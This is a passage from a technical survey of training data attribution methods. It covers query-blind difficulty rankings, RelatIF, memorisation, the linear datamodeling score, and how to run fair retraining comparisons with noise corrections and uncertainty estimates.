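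Mean attribution turns any scorer into a query-blind ranking by averaging its scores over many queries. For scorers of the form $g_q^\top R\,g_z$, this average is a single product with the mean query gradient $\bar g$. The ranking is a close control for the original scorer because both use the same layers, checkpoint and curvature. The queries should come from outside the training set, because the training gradients average to zero at a minimum of the training loss, and averaging over them would give every example a score of zero. Positive and negative scores also cancel in the average. Averaging absolute values avoids this and finds examples that affect many queries in either direction, but it requires computing the individual scores first.

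These measures can disagree even in a tiny model. Ranking the four examples worked by hand earlier by loss gives C, D, B, A. Ranking them by gradient length gives B, C, D, A, with lengths of 2.24, 2, 1.5 and 0.5. B comes first despite its moderate residual because its features are the largest. Ranking by self-influence under the influence function gives the same order as loss, with scores of 1.09, 1.02, 0.82 and 0.11 for C, D, B and A.

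### Why hard examples get high scores

In Li and colleagues' decomposition, every Grad-Dot score contains the training example's error signal, which shrinks towards zero as the model fits the example. Examples that the model fits almost perfectly therefore score close to zero for any query, and the examples with large scores are mostly ones the model still gets wrong or is unsure about.

Paul and colleagues give this a formal basis. They show that removing example $z$ from one training step changes the rate at which the loss falls on another example by at most $c\,\lVert g_z\rVert$, where $c$ does not depend on $z$. An example with a small gradient therefore has little effect in that step, but one with a large gradient may also have little effect, because its gradient may be perpendicular to the query's or cancel against others.

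The bound also gives little information about training as a whole. An example can have a low loss at the end because it and others like it shaped the model earlier. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) calls the resulting underestimate of influence a "low-loss penalty". In that paper's experiment with a classifier for both CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, low loss did not mean that an example and others like it lacked influence. The problem is serious for planted data, since a group of similar malicious examples can lower the loss of every example in the group. The paper proposes rescaling each gradient to unit length, which turns Grad-Dot into Grad-Cos.

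Vo, Nguyen and Gupta (2026), in *TAKE*, call the opposite side of this problem "hard-sample bias". They were building very small text datasets to stand in for large ones and found self-influence at a single checkpoint unsuitable for choosing the contents, because it favours noisy examples. Their proof assumes that at the end of training every clean example has a gradient no longer than $\epsilon$ and every noisy example has one at least as long as $\delta$. The average self-influence of the noisy examples then exceeds that of the clean ones by at least

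$$\frac{\delta^2-\kappa\,\epsilon^2}{h_{\max}}$$

where $h_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the loss and $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. This is positive only if $\delta/\epsilon$ is greater than $\sqrt\kappa$. Vo and colleagues consider that a mild condition, but with a curvature ratio of one million the noisy gradients would have to be more than a thousand times as long as the clean ones. For the squared gradient length, $\kappa$ and $h_{\max}$ are both 1, and the result holds whenever $\delta$ exceeds $\epsilon$.

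The proof assumes that noisy examples keep long gradients, which is most of its conclusion, and large networks often break that assumption. When Garima and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong, it reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set, so it had fitted nearly all the wrong labels. In such a model, earlier checkpoints can reveal difficulty that is no longer visible at the last one. Vo and colleagues also use earlier checkpoints, but for a different purpose. They record gradient lengths throughout training, rescale them so that each checkpoint has the same total, and combine them with weights that favour clean and moderately hard examples over noisy ones.

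A scorer should rank a mislabelled example above a clean one if deleting the mislabelled one would change the model's behaviour on the query more. A scorer can therefore rank examples correctly for attribution even if it gives low ranks to those that would make a good small training set.

### Relative influence

In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured how often influence functions return the same hard examples for different queries. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and took the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. The resulting 50,000 selections included only 4,869 different images, and the model gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.51. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, the model gave the correct label of the most helpful image for each query an average probability of 0.17, and it misclassified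 most of these images.

To find examples more specific to the query, Barshan and colleagues limit how much the rest of the model may change. They ask which training example could alter the query's loss the most if its weight in training were adjusted, provided the parameters move no further than a fixed distance. Changing the weight of $z$ by a small amount $w$ changes the query's loss by $w\,s(q,z)$ and moves the parameters by $w\,\lVert H^{-1}g_z\rVert$. An example that moves the parameters twice as far per unit of weight is therefore allowed half the adjustment. Dividing by that movement gives the first of their two scores. The second limits the expected squared change in loss instead, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions:

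$$\frac{s(q,z)}{\lVert H^{-1}g_z\rVert}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{s(q,z)}{\sqrt{s(z,z)}}$$

If the identity matrix replaces the inverse Hessian, the denominators of both RelatIF scores become the gradient length, and both scores rank examples exactly as Grad-Cos does. RelatIF is in effect Grad-Cos with a curvature correction. In linear regression with one output, the size of the training residual cancels out of both scores, leaving only its sign. In the four examples worked by hand, both scores move A from second place to first, although A has the lowest loss.

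On CIFAR-10, the second score spread the 50,000 places over 26,550 images, with an average probability of 0.92 for the correct label. Barshan and colleagues also trained a network to predict the language of a surname. For the Russian name Vasyukov, the influence function returned Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese, such as Bakai and Jugai. RelatIF returned Gasyukov, Tsayukov and other names with the same ending.

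Plausible examples are weak evidence, but Barshan and colleagues also ran a retraining test. For each of 100 digit images, they deleted the top-ranked training image under each score and retrained the logistic regression. The query's loss changed by 0.0106 on average for the influence function's choice and by 0.0084 and 0.0086 for the two relative (RelatIF) scores, but these differences are within the standard errors. The total change in loss over the training set, measured as the root of the summed squares, was much smaller with the relative scores, at 0.080 and 0.068 compared with 0.879 for the influence function. The relative scores therefore found examples whose effects were more specific to the query, but the test gave no evidence that their effects on the query were larger.

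Suppressing hard examples can also remove the ones that attribution should return. In *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) planted labelling rules in a set of text messages, including a rule that marked every message in French as spam. For queries that met a rule's condition, they measured the share of returned training examples that also met it. With ten examples per query, the share was 0.82 for the influence function and 0.3 for RelatIF. Messages that followed or broke the planted rules tended to have a high loss, so RelatIF ranked them lower.

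Nematov and colleagues also found the same ambiguous, high-loss images recurring across queries in a classifier of dogs and fish, whether they used influence functions, TracIn or datamodels. Datamodels estimate each example's effect from many models trained on random subsets rather than from gradients, so the gradient formula can't be the only reason hard examples are prominent. Some of them probably do affect many predictions.

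### Rare examples and wrong labels

High difficulty can mean that an example is unusual and useful, or that its label is wrong. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, studied both kinds through memorisation, which they define as

$$\text{mem}(z)=P(\text{correct on } z \mid \text{trained with } z)-P(\text{correct on } z\mid\text{trained without } z)$$

This is self-influence measured by retraining, with accuracy in place of loss. A value near 1 means the model gets the example right only if it was trained on that example. Estimating it by deleting one example at a time would take millions of training runs for a set of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data, so they could use the same models to compare training with and without each example. They still needed 4,000 models for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100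 classes, and 2,000 for ImageNet.

Retraining only the last layer on the random subsets takes less compute than retraining the whole network, but it failed to detect most memorised examples. With the other layers trained once and then frozen, this method found 38 CIFAR-100 images with memorisation above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when the whole network was retrained. The frozen layers had already learned the memorised examples.

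Images with values near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. The images with values of at least 0.3, about 32% of ImageNet's training set, were useful as a group. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images.

The benefit can be very concentrated. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of correctly classifying a particular test image of the same class by at least 0.15. The pairs involved 888 test images, and for 774 of them only one training image had an effect that large. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most about 2% of the training data, cut accuracy on the 888 test images from 72% to 45%. Overall accuracy fell by 2.54 percentage points, of which those 888 images accounted for 2.38.

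A query-blind ranking can put such a training image near the top, but it does so for all 10,000 test images, even though the image matters for only one or two. It may also put a mislabelled image beside it. In Feldman's theory of long-tailed data, where rare types of example make up a large share of the data, a learner often can't distinguish a useful one-off from an error using the training set alone. Paul and colleagues found that including errors hurt accuracy. When they kept 40% of CIFAR-10, accuracy was best if they left out about the 500 images with the highest EL2N scores. After they randomised 10% of the labels, they had to leave out more to get the best accuracy.

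Paul and colleagues found that, in a network trained on CIFAR-100, memorisation did not correlate with GraNd, EL2N or forgetting counts, all of which take less compute. A scorer that beats one difficulty ranking may not beat the others, so a comparison should include more than one.

Even a perfect measure of difficulty would not show whether an example helps or harms a particular query, and neither did the loss in the worked example. If the query's target there were 1 instead of −1, every Grad-Dot score would change sign and D would go from the most harmful example to the most helpful, with no change in its loss. Any fixed ranking that correlated at 0.3 with the original scores would correlate at −0.3 with the reversed ones. Similarly, a photograph of a cat labelled as a dog may harm predictions for similar cats and help those for similar dogs.

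### Finding wrong labels does not test attribution to a query

Researchers often test attribution methods by how well they find mislabelled training data. They usually corrupt some labels, train a model, rank the examples by self-influence and count how many corrupted ones come near the top. Garima and colleagues changed 10% of CIFAR-10's labels to the most probable wrong class. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the changed examples with TracIn and less than half with the influence function, compared with the 20% expected from a random order.

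This is a useful result for cleaning data, but the task never involves a separate query. In a square table of scores for every pair of training examples, the test uses only the diagonal. Two scorers with the same diagonal would get the same result even if their scores for every other pair differed. The task doesn't require an attribution method either. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of CIFAR-10's labels, the network forgot the mislabelled images most, and it forgot every one of them at least once.

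Grad-Cos shows that the test can be misleading. The cosine between a gradient and itself is 1, so every example has the same self-score and the ranking is no better than chance. Yet in the benchmark by Deng and colleagues, Grad-Cos predicted the outputs of retrained models better than chance, for both neural networks and logistic regression. For neural networks in the same benchmark, an influence function that approximates the curvature with Arnoldi iteration found wrong labels better than chance but did not beat chance at predicting the outputs of retrained models.

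Averaging influence over queries can also find wrong labels. Benihaddadene and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels in 38 tabular datasets and measured the probability that a corrupted example would rank above a clean one. It was 0.89 for self-influence and 0.86 for averaged influence. Averaging produces one ranking for all queries, so its success is not evidence of query-specific attribution.

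### Influence on the final parameters

Some measures dispense with the query without measuring difficulty. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, define an example's contribution as the amount by which its training update reduces the squared distance to the final parameters $\theta^*$. Let $\theta_c$ and $\theta_{c'}$ be consecutive checkpoints and $\eta$ the learning rate. For an example that the model saw between them, the contribution is approximately

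$$-\eta\, g_z^\top v,\qquad v = 2(\theta^*-\theta_c)-(\theta_{c'}-\theta_c)$$

This score has the same form as Grad-Dot, with a fixed direction $v$ in place of the query's gradient. Unlike a loss ranking, it is signed, and is negative when an example's update leads away from the final parameters. Before the approximation, the formula also contains a penalty that grows with the squared length of the example's update. Nishida and colleagues point out that this penalty lowers the scores of mislabelled examples, which self-influence would rank near the top.

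They applied the measure to 18 training runs of Pythia, a family of open language models with 154 public checkpoints per run. Difficulty mattered mainly in the middle of training. At that stage in a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the fifth of the texts that a larger Pythia model predicted worst supplied about 25% of the total contribution after rescaling, and the easiest fifth supplied about 15%. Early and late in training, all five groups supplied roughly equal shares. The proportion of examples with negative contributions was at most about 1% for most of the first half of training and rose to between 8 and 10% near the end.

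The approximation is weakest early in training. In the smallest model, its rank correlation with the exact contribution was 0.59 in an early interval, 0.81 in a middle one and 0.95 in a late one. The approximation also assumes plain gradient descent, although the Pythia models used an adaptive optimiser. The ranking depends on the choice of endpoint too. Using the checkpoint from step 140,000 instead of the final one at step 143,000 barely changed the ranking, but much earlier endpoints changed it considerably. A long move in a flat direction may also leave the model's outputs almost unchanged, so distance between parameters doesn't measure change in behaviour.

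Nishida and colleagues compared their measure with a TracIn-style score that used texts from a single subject area as queries. Their measure favoured literature early in training, and science and computing later. The query-based scores did not consistently show this shift. Early in training, their top examples came disproportionately from the queries' subject, especially when that subject was science.

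## Setting up a fair retraining comparison

A full scorer, Grad-Dot and a difficulty ranking can rank the same training examples differently, and retraining can show which ranking best predicts the effect of removing data. Wang and colleagues list three standard tests: deleting one example at a time, training on random subsets, and deleting the examples that a scorer ranks highest. Each test takes hundreds or thousands of training runs. Choices about random seeds, model averaging and tuning can change the results by more than the real gap between two scorers.

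### Leave-one-out retraining

The most direct test measures $\Delta(q,z)$, the change in the query's loss after retraining from scratch without one example. The experimenter repeats this for a sample of training examples and correlates the measured changes with the scores. The test needs one training run for each combination of deleted example and random seed, and the same runs work for every query and scorer. A correlation near 1 means the scorer ranks individual examples by their real effects.

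For the four examples worked by hand earlier, the exact changes in loss have a rank correlation of 0.63 with the Grad-Dot scores and also with the undamped influence function scores. The correlation is 0.32 for Grad-Cos and 0.21 for the ranking by loss.

That linear model has a single solution, but a neural network ends up with different parameters each time it trains. Even on the same data, random starting values and batch order change the loss on the query, usually far more than removing one example in 50,000 does. Changing many examples at once produces a stronger signal. If the effects of examples simply add up, the outputs of models trained on random halves of $n$ examples vary $\sqrt n/2$ times as much as the outputs after single deletions, or about 112 times as much for 50,000 examples.

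### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues introduced LDS to test predictions about such random subsets. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw 100 random subsets, each containing half of the training set, and train five models from scratch on each one with different random seeds.
2. Record each model's output for the query, and average the five outputs for each subset.
3. For each subset, add up the scores of the examples in it. This sum is the scorer's prediction.
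4. Rank the 100 subsets by average output and again by predicted output, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of ranks (Spearman's correlation).

They repeat steps 2 to 4 for 2,000 queries and average the correlations. For classifiers, the output is the log-odds of the correct class, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. If the output is the loss instead, the predictions need a minus sign, because helpful examples lower the loss. Without the minus sign, a good scorer would get a negative LDS.

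An LDS of 1 means the summed scores put the subsets in the same order as retraining does, and an LDS near 0 means the two orders are unrelated. A ranking that ignores the query can also get a positive LDS, up to a limit that depends on how similarly different queries respond to the data. Calculating the LDS of such a ranking requires a number for each example, such as its loss, because an order alone can't be summed.

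The same 500 models work for every query and scorer, so adding Grad-Dot and a difficulty ranking requires no further retraining. The comparison may not require any new retraining at all, because *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) released the outputs of 12,000 models trained on CIFAR-10, covering 300 subsets with 40 seeds each. It also released outputs for 8,000 BERT models fine-tuned on QNLI, a question-answering task, and 8,000 GPT-2 models fine-tuned on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles.

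LDS assumes that the effect of a group is the sum of its members' effects, and the four hand-worked examples show how this can fail. The next table gives the query's loss after training on each possible pair, with the summed scores. (Training on A and D alone leaves the second parameter undetermined, but the query doesn't use it.)

| Training pair | Query's loss | Grad-Dot sum | Influence function sum |
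|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.125 | 1.5 | 0.318 |
| A, C | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.591 |
| A, D | 1.125 | −1 | −0.455 |
| B, C | 8 | 1 | 0.455 |
| B, D | 3.125 | −0.5 | −0.591 |
| C, D | 3.125 | −1.5 | −0.318 |

Both scorers get an LDS of 0.26 for this query, well below their 0.63 in the leave-one-out test. B and C are the most helpful examples individually, and both scorers rank the pair second. But a model trained only on B and C predicts −5 for a target of −1, the worst result in the table.

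Sums work much better for large random subsets. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 CIFAR-10 models on random halves of the training set. For each query, they fitted one weight per training image to predict the models' outputs. Summing the weights of the images in a new subset predicted the outputs with a correlation above 0.99. That figure pools all the queries, so it partly reflects differences in how easy the images are to classify, but the relationship was also strong for individual queries. LDS avoids this problem by calculating a correlation for each query before averaging.

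Subset size also matters. Ilyas and colleagues found that the best subset size for fitting datamodels depended on the kind of deletion being predicted. An LDS measured on subsets containing half the training data therefore may not indicate how well a scorer predicts the effect of removing a few dozen examples.

### Removing the top-ranked examples

The removal test more directly measures which training examples a particular prediction depends on, which is what many users want to know. In the version that counts flipped predictions, Bae and colleagues first trained on the full data with five seeds and chose 100 test examples that all five models classified correctly. For each of these queries and each scorer, they deleted the $k$ training examples with the highest scores, retrained with three seeds, and checked whether the models now misclassified the query on average. They repeated this for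 larger values of $k$ and stopped testing a query once its prediction flipped. The resulting curve shows the share of queries whose predictions flip after at most $k$ deletions. A higher curve means the scorer is better at finding examples the predictions depend on.

Unlike LDS, this test requires new models for every scorer and every query. With six deletion sizes, 100 queries and three seeds, one scorer needs up to 1,800 training runs, and adding Grad-Dot requires up to 1,800 more. Pooling the deletions for several queries would require fewer runs, but the result would no longer isolate the effect on each query.

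When deleting a set of training examples flips a query's prediction, the size of that set is an upper limit on the smallest number of deletions that would flip it, and a better scorer finds a smaller set. Ilyas and colleagues estimated the smallest set of training images whose removal would make models misclassify a CIFAR-10 query on average. When they used datamodels to choose the images, fewer than 40 deletions were enough for 20% of the queries. The best alternative they tried took more than 600 deletions to reach the same share. A prediction that survives the deletion of a scorer's top 600 examples may therefore still depend on a much smaller set that the scorer missed.

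Stopping at the first flip also makes the curve rise by chance. If training noise flips a query with a probability of 5% at each deletion size, independently, then 26% of queries flip at least once over six sizes. A random-deletion control needs the same sizes, seeds and stopping rule. Recording the margin, which is the model's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class, also helps. A flip shows only that the margin fell below zero, and a query whose margin starts just above zero flips easily.

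Generated images have no correct class, so the effect of retraining can't be measured by counting flipped predictions. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) instead regenerated 60 images from the same random seeds after retraining, and compared them with the originals by pixel distance and by similarity under the CLIP image encoder. As a control, it retrained without 1,000 random training images.

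*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) lets each scorer delete only examples from the query's class. Some scorers strongly favour examples with the query's label. Deleting 1,000 of the 5,000 cats in CIFAR-10 makes a model less likely to predict "cat" for almost any image, so a scorer could change the predictions for many cat queries without identifying which cats matter to each one. This advantage disappears if every method, including random deletion, has to choose among cats.

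Tailor and colleagues caution that the restriction may also amplify the effect of the deletions in their results. It probably helps some scorers more than others. Tailor and colleagues' scores have no sign, so they can't distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones. Park and colleagues found that the most helpful examples for a query usually share its class and the most harmful ones usually don't, so limiting the choice to one class supplies much of the missing information. Grad-Dot scores already have a sign, so Grad-Dot gains less. The restriction also prevents a scorer from getting credit for finding influential examples in other classes. Running the test with and without the restriction would show how much it affects the comparison.

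### Noise in the retrained models

Two models trained on the same subset give different outputs for the same query. Each output is an expected value, which depends on the subset, plus noise from that run's random seed. No scorer can predict the noise, so it lowers every scorer's LDS.

Let $\lambda$ be the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the expected outputs across subsets. (It is unrelated to damping, which uses the same symbol.) Averaging $R$ runs per subset divides the noise variance by $R$ and leaves the covariance with the scores unchanged. Vary and colleagues therefore relate the measured correlation $\rho_R$ to the noise-free correlation $\rho$ by

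$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

For CIFAR-10, they estimate $\lambda$ at 3.43, so the noise variance is more than three times the signal variance. With five runs per subset, the noise multiplies the correlation by $1/\sqrt{1.686} = 0.77$, so a true LDS of 0.40 would be measured as about 0.31. The table shows what the measured LDS would be on each dataset for the same true value.

| Dataset and model | $\lambda$ | One run | Five runs | Twenty runs |
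|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The CIFAR-10 models start from random parameters, while the two language models start from a fixed pretrained checkpoint. This probably explains much of the difference. LDS values from studies with different datasets or numbers of seeds are therefore not directly comparable.

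Within one study, the noise shrinks every scorer's value by the same factor for a given query, so it doesn't favour any scorer, but it does narrow the gap between them. On CIFAR-10 with five runs, true values of 0.40 and 0.30 are measured as 0.31 and 0.23, which reduces the gap from 0.10 to 0.08. With a single run, the gap would be less than 0.05.

The formula also shows why leave-one-out tests are so hard to run on neural networks. If effects add up and the noise stays the same, the signal variance for single deletions from 50,000 examples is 12,500 times smaller than for random halves. On CIFAR-10, $\lambda$ would be about 43,000, so it would take about 43,000 runs per deleted example just to bring the noise variance down to that of the signal.

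#### Correcting for the noise

Repeating runs on the same subset makes it possible to estimate the noise and correct for it. Vary and colleagues calculate the variance between runs for each subset and average it over the subsets. They divide this average by $R$ and subtract the quotient from the variance of the subsets' average outputs to estimate the signal variance. They then recompute the correlation with this smaller variance.

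Suppose each subset has two runs, the variance between runs on the same subset is 3.43, and the variance of the two-run averages across subsets is 2.715. Noise accounts for 3.43/2 = 1.715 of that second variance, leaving 1 for the signal. The corrected correlation is $\sqrt{2.715} = 1.65$ times the measured one.

The correction needs only two runs per subset, so 500 runs cover 250 subsets instead of the 100 possible with five runs each. On CIFAR-10, the corrected estimate from two runs per subset had much less bias than an uncorrected estimate from 20 runs. The same approach can reproduce the usual five-run LDS for comparison with earlier studies. Vary and colleagues did this with two runs per subset on the three datasets and needed two to five times fewer retrainings for the same accuracy.

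The derivation applies to Pearson's correlation, which uses the values themselves, whereas LDS uses ranks. Vary and colleagues convert between the two by assuming that predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution:

$$\rho_{\text{Spearman}} = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\rho_{\text{Pearson}}}{2}\right)$$

Across 220 combinations of dataset, scorer and number of runs, the two correlations differed by up to about 0.02, and the conversion accounted for all but 0.006 of the difference. The conversion was least accurate on WikiText-2, where the outputs were clearly not normally distributed.

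Using few subsets causes a separate bias. With $M$ subsets, the expected Spearman correlation differs from its true value by $3(\tau-\rho)/(M+1)$, where $\tau$ is Kendall's correlation, a measure based on how many pairs appear in the same order in both rankings. Kendall's correlation is usually closer to zero, so the measured LDS is too. Under a normal distribution, a true LDS of 0.40 loses only 0.004 with 100 subsets but 0.076 with four. Averaging over thousands of queries does not remove this bias, but it has an exact correction:

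$$\hat\rho_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(M+1)\,\hat\rho-3\,\hat\tau}{M-2}$$

In a test on CIFAR-10, this estimate was as accurate with 32 subsets as the ordinary one with 96.

### Averaging the scores over several models

The scores also contain noise, because they come from models with their own random seeds. Park and colleagues average over several models because the training data can't explain differences caused only by the seed. This raises LDS for the same reason that averaging retrained outputs does. Let $c$ be the variance of the noise in a one-model scorer's predictions, divided by the variance of its noise-free predictions across subsets. With $E$ models in the average, LDS is approximately proportional to $1/\sqrt{1+c/E}$.

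If $c$ is 2, this factor is 0.58 for one model and 0.91 for ten, so averaging ten models multiplies the LDS by 1.58 with no change of method. Comparing a ten-model scorer with one-model Grad-Dot could therefore give an LDS of 0.30 against 0.19 even if the two methods were identical. A fair comparison has to average Grad-Dot over as many models as the other scorer, preferably the same ones.

Using the same models for Grad-Dot and TRAK matters because a model's training data affects its gradients. For TRAK, Park and colleagues train each model on a random half of the data. The examples left out tend to have higher losses and longer gradients than they would in a model trained on everything. Switching to full-data models for Grad-Dot would therefore change its ranking for reasons unrelated to curvature.

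Readers can easily misread how many models a published result uses. In Vary and colleagues' notation, TRAK-10 combines ten models into one set of scores. Averaging ten such sets uses 100 models, so an equal comparison would give Grad-Dot all 100.

Scorers can have different values of $c$, so one may gain more from averaging than another. A few models are enough to estimate this. The variance of the difference between two models' predictions, divided by two, gives the noise variance, because the part they share cancels out. The LDS of a larger average then follows from that of a small one with $K$ models:

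$$\text{LDS}_E \approx \text{LDS}_K\,\sqrt{\frac{1+c/K}{1+c/E}}$$

On all three datasets, Vary and colleagues' forecasts were within 0.008 of the measured values. Most forecasts used only two sets of scores, but single-model TRAK on CIFAR-10 needed five because its scores were noisier. Reporting results for both a single model and an average over more models would show whether a scorer's advantage over Grad-Dot comes from the method or from how much it gains from averaging.

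The models that produce the scores must also be separate from the models used to evaluate them. If one model does both, the same random noise enters the predictions and the outputs, which can create a correlation unrelated to the training data.

### Tuning without favouring the scorer

Unlike Grad-Dot, a curvature method has a damping value to tune. In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li, Le and colleagues (2025) tried damping values of 0.005, 0.05, 0.5, 5 and 50 for every method except TracIn. They ran TracIn on only the final checkpoint, which makes it the same as Grad-Dot.

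Very large damping reproduces Grad-Dot, so if both methods use the same gradients, the best result from a sweep that includes large enough values will be at least about as good as Grad-Dot's on the tuning queries. Reporting that result would make the curvature correction look harmless or helpful even if it had no real value. The experimenter should therefore choose the damping on one set of queries and report results on another, where the chosen value can do worse than Grad-Dot.

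It is safer to use separate retrained models, not just separate queries, for tuning and final evaluation. All queries share the same training runs, so a damping value that happens to fit the noise in those runs may also look good on new queries. With 300 subsets, for example, 100 could be used for tuning and 200 for the final evaluation.

Plotting LDS against damping is more informative than reporting the best value alone, and *Diffusion Attribution Score* does this for two image datasets. Wang and colleagues found that LDS usually rises and then falls as damping increases, and proved under some technical assumptions that it rises at first. The curve should level off at Grad-Dot's LDS as damping increases further. If its peak is barely above that level, the curvature correction contributes little.

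Wang and colleagues also devised a way to choose the damping without any retrained models. Let $a_i$ be the component of the query's gradient along direction $i$, $h_i$ the curvature, and $u_i$ the weight that the damped inverse gives that direction, which is one divided by the sum of its curvature and the damping. They compute

$$\xi = \frac{\sum_i h_i a_i^2 u_i^2}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_i h_i a_i^2 u_i\right)\left(\sum_i h_i a_i^2 u_i^3\right)}}$$

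and choose the damping for which the average of $\xi$ over a set of validation queries is closest to 0.5. The index lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 when all the directions that contribute to it receive the same weight, as they do in Grad-Dot. In the two-parameter example from the start, a damping of 20 made the influence function rank the examples as Grad-Dot does, and $\xi$ is then 0.998. Aiming for 0.5 therefore keeps the damping well below the level at which the curvature correction disappears. In six combinations of dataset, model and projection size, this rule did much better than no damping and often came close to the best value. Setting the damping at a fixed percentile of the curvatures was less reliable.

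Settings other than damping can also favour a scorer. TRAK's final step moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to zero. Park and colleagues choose that amount by maximising LDS on a set of trained models. Tailor and colleagues tune a noise parameter between $10^{-6}$ and $10^6$ on held-out data. Equivalent tuning for Grad-Dot means applying the same thresholding and choosing its layers and checkpoint on the tuning queries.

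Such choices can make a large difference. Li, Le and colleagues learned a weight for each layer and applied the weights to several scorers. On an ImageNet classifier, this alone raised Grad-Dot's LDS from 0.11 to 0.24. They learned the weights on 1,000 images held out from both training and evaluation. If they had applied the weights only to the full scorer, its curvature correction would have seemed to produce a gain that the weights can also give Grad-Dot.

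### Reporting the difference and its uncertainty

To compare the scorer with Grad-Dot, the experimenter subtracts Grad-Dot's LDS from the scorer's for each query, using the same subsets and retrained models for both, and averages the differences. The standard error over queries is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of queries. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average.

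Pairing the results narrows the interval because some queries are hard for both methods. Suppose each method's LDS has a standard deviation of 0.2 across 1,000 queries and the two sets of values have a correlation of 0.9. The paired interval for the difference is ±0.006. Treating the two sets as independent would give ±0.018, which is too wide to detect a real difference of 0.01.

Li, Le and colleagues test a scorer by training the model for one more step on the scorer's top 128 examples and measuring how much better it then predicts the query's text. Learned layer weights raised TRAK's result from 7.77% to 7.88%. The paired change for each query averaged 0.10 ± 0.05 percentage points, so this small gain was distinguishable from zero.

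An interval over queries does not cover uncertainty from the retraining runs. One unusual run affects the outputs for thousands of queries at once, and adding queries doesn't average that out. Park and colleagues therefore calculate their intervals by resampling the training subsets. Vary and colleagues use a jackknife, which repeats the calculation with part of the data left out. They divide the subsets at random into 20 groups and recompute the result without each group in turn. Applied to the difference $D$ between two scorers, the standard error is

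$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{19}{20}\sum_{g=1}^{20}\left(D_{-g}-\bar D\right)^2}$$

where $D_{-g}$ is the difference without group $g$ and $\bar D$ is the average of the 20 values. All runs on a subset have to stay together, and any noise correction has to be recalculated each time. The jackknife also avoids a problem with resampling, which draws some subsets more than once and so creates tied ranks that the correction for few subsets does not allow for.

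The interval over queries indicates how much the result might change with other queries, and the interval over subsets indicates how much it might change with new retraining runs, so it is best to report both. Adding the two squared standard errors and taking the square root gives a slightly cautious combined standard error. Neither interval accounts for the choice of models that produced the scores, so if ten models are available, it is worth repeating the comparison with two separate groups of five.

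Removal tests need the same treatment, and their results are quite uncertain with the usual number of queries. Suppose a scorer flips 40 of 100 queries and Grad-Dot flips 32, with 27 in common. That leaves 13 queries that only the scorer flips and five that only Grad-Dot flips. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a paired 95% interval from about −0.2 to 16.2, so it could still be due to the choice of queries. With 400 queries and the same proportions, the interval would be about 4 to 12 points.

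## Testing whether a score depends on the query

A ranking that ignores the query can still predict the results of retraining, because some training subsets produce models that are better on almost every query. Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 training labels are wrong. A random half of the data usually contains about 2,430 to 2,570 of them, and a model trained on a half with fewer wrong labels should do slightly better on most queries. A scorer could then get a positive LDS just by giving the wrongly labelled examples the same low scores for every query.

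### The most a query-blind score can achieve

If the scores don't depend on the query, every query gets the same prediction for each subset, which limits how well the predictions can fit the retrained outputs on average.

Let $z_q$ be the list of retrained outputs for query $q$, with one entry per subset, shifted to an average of zero and rescaled to length 1. The inner product of two such lists is the Pearson correlation between the outputs for two queries. Let $u$ be the list of query-blind predictions, standardised in the same way, and let $\bar z$ be the average of the $z_q$ over $Q$ queries. The average correlation between predictions and outputs is then

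$$\frac1Q\sum_q u^\top z_q = u^\top\bar z \;\le\; \lVert\bar z\rVert = \sqrt{\frac{1}{Q^2}\sum_{q,q'} z_q^\top z_{q'}} = \sqrt{\bar r}$$

The inequality holds because the inner product of a vector with a unit vector can't exceed the first vector's length. Here $\bar r$ is the mean entry of the query-by-query correlation matrix. If $\bar r$ is 0.09, no query-blind score can have an average correlation above 0.30. The bound applies exactly to LDS if ranks replace the outputs before the calculation.

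A small shared effect is enough for a respectable score. If a component common to all queries accounts for 9% of the variance in each output, the outputs of any two queries have a correlation of 0.09, and predicting that component alone gives an LDS of about 0.30. Reaching the ceiling requires predicting $\bar z$ exactly. A sum of fixed scores may not be able to do that, but it can probably come close. Ilyas and colleagues found that sums of per-example weights predict individual outputs well, and averaging those weights over queries gives one fixed set of scores. A ranking by loss would probably fall well short of the ceiling, so the difficulty rankings still need to be tested directly.

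The diagonal entries of the matrix are all 1, so they contribute $1/Q$ to $\bar r$. This is negligible with 2,000 queries, but with ten unrelated queries it puts the ceiling at 0.32. Queries that respond in opposite directions lower $\bar r$. For example, if extra cat photographs help cat queries and hurt dog queries, no single prediction can fit both.

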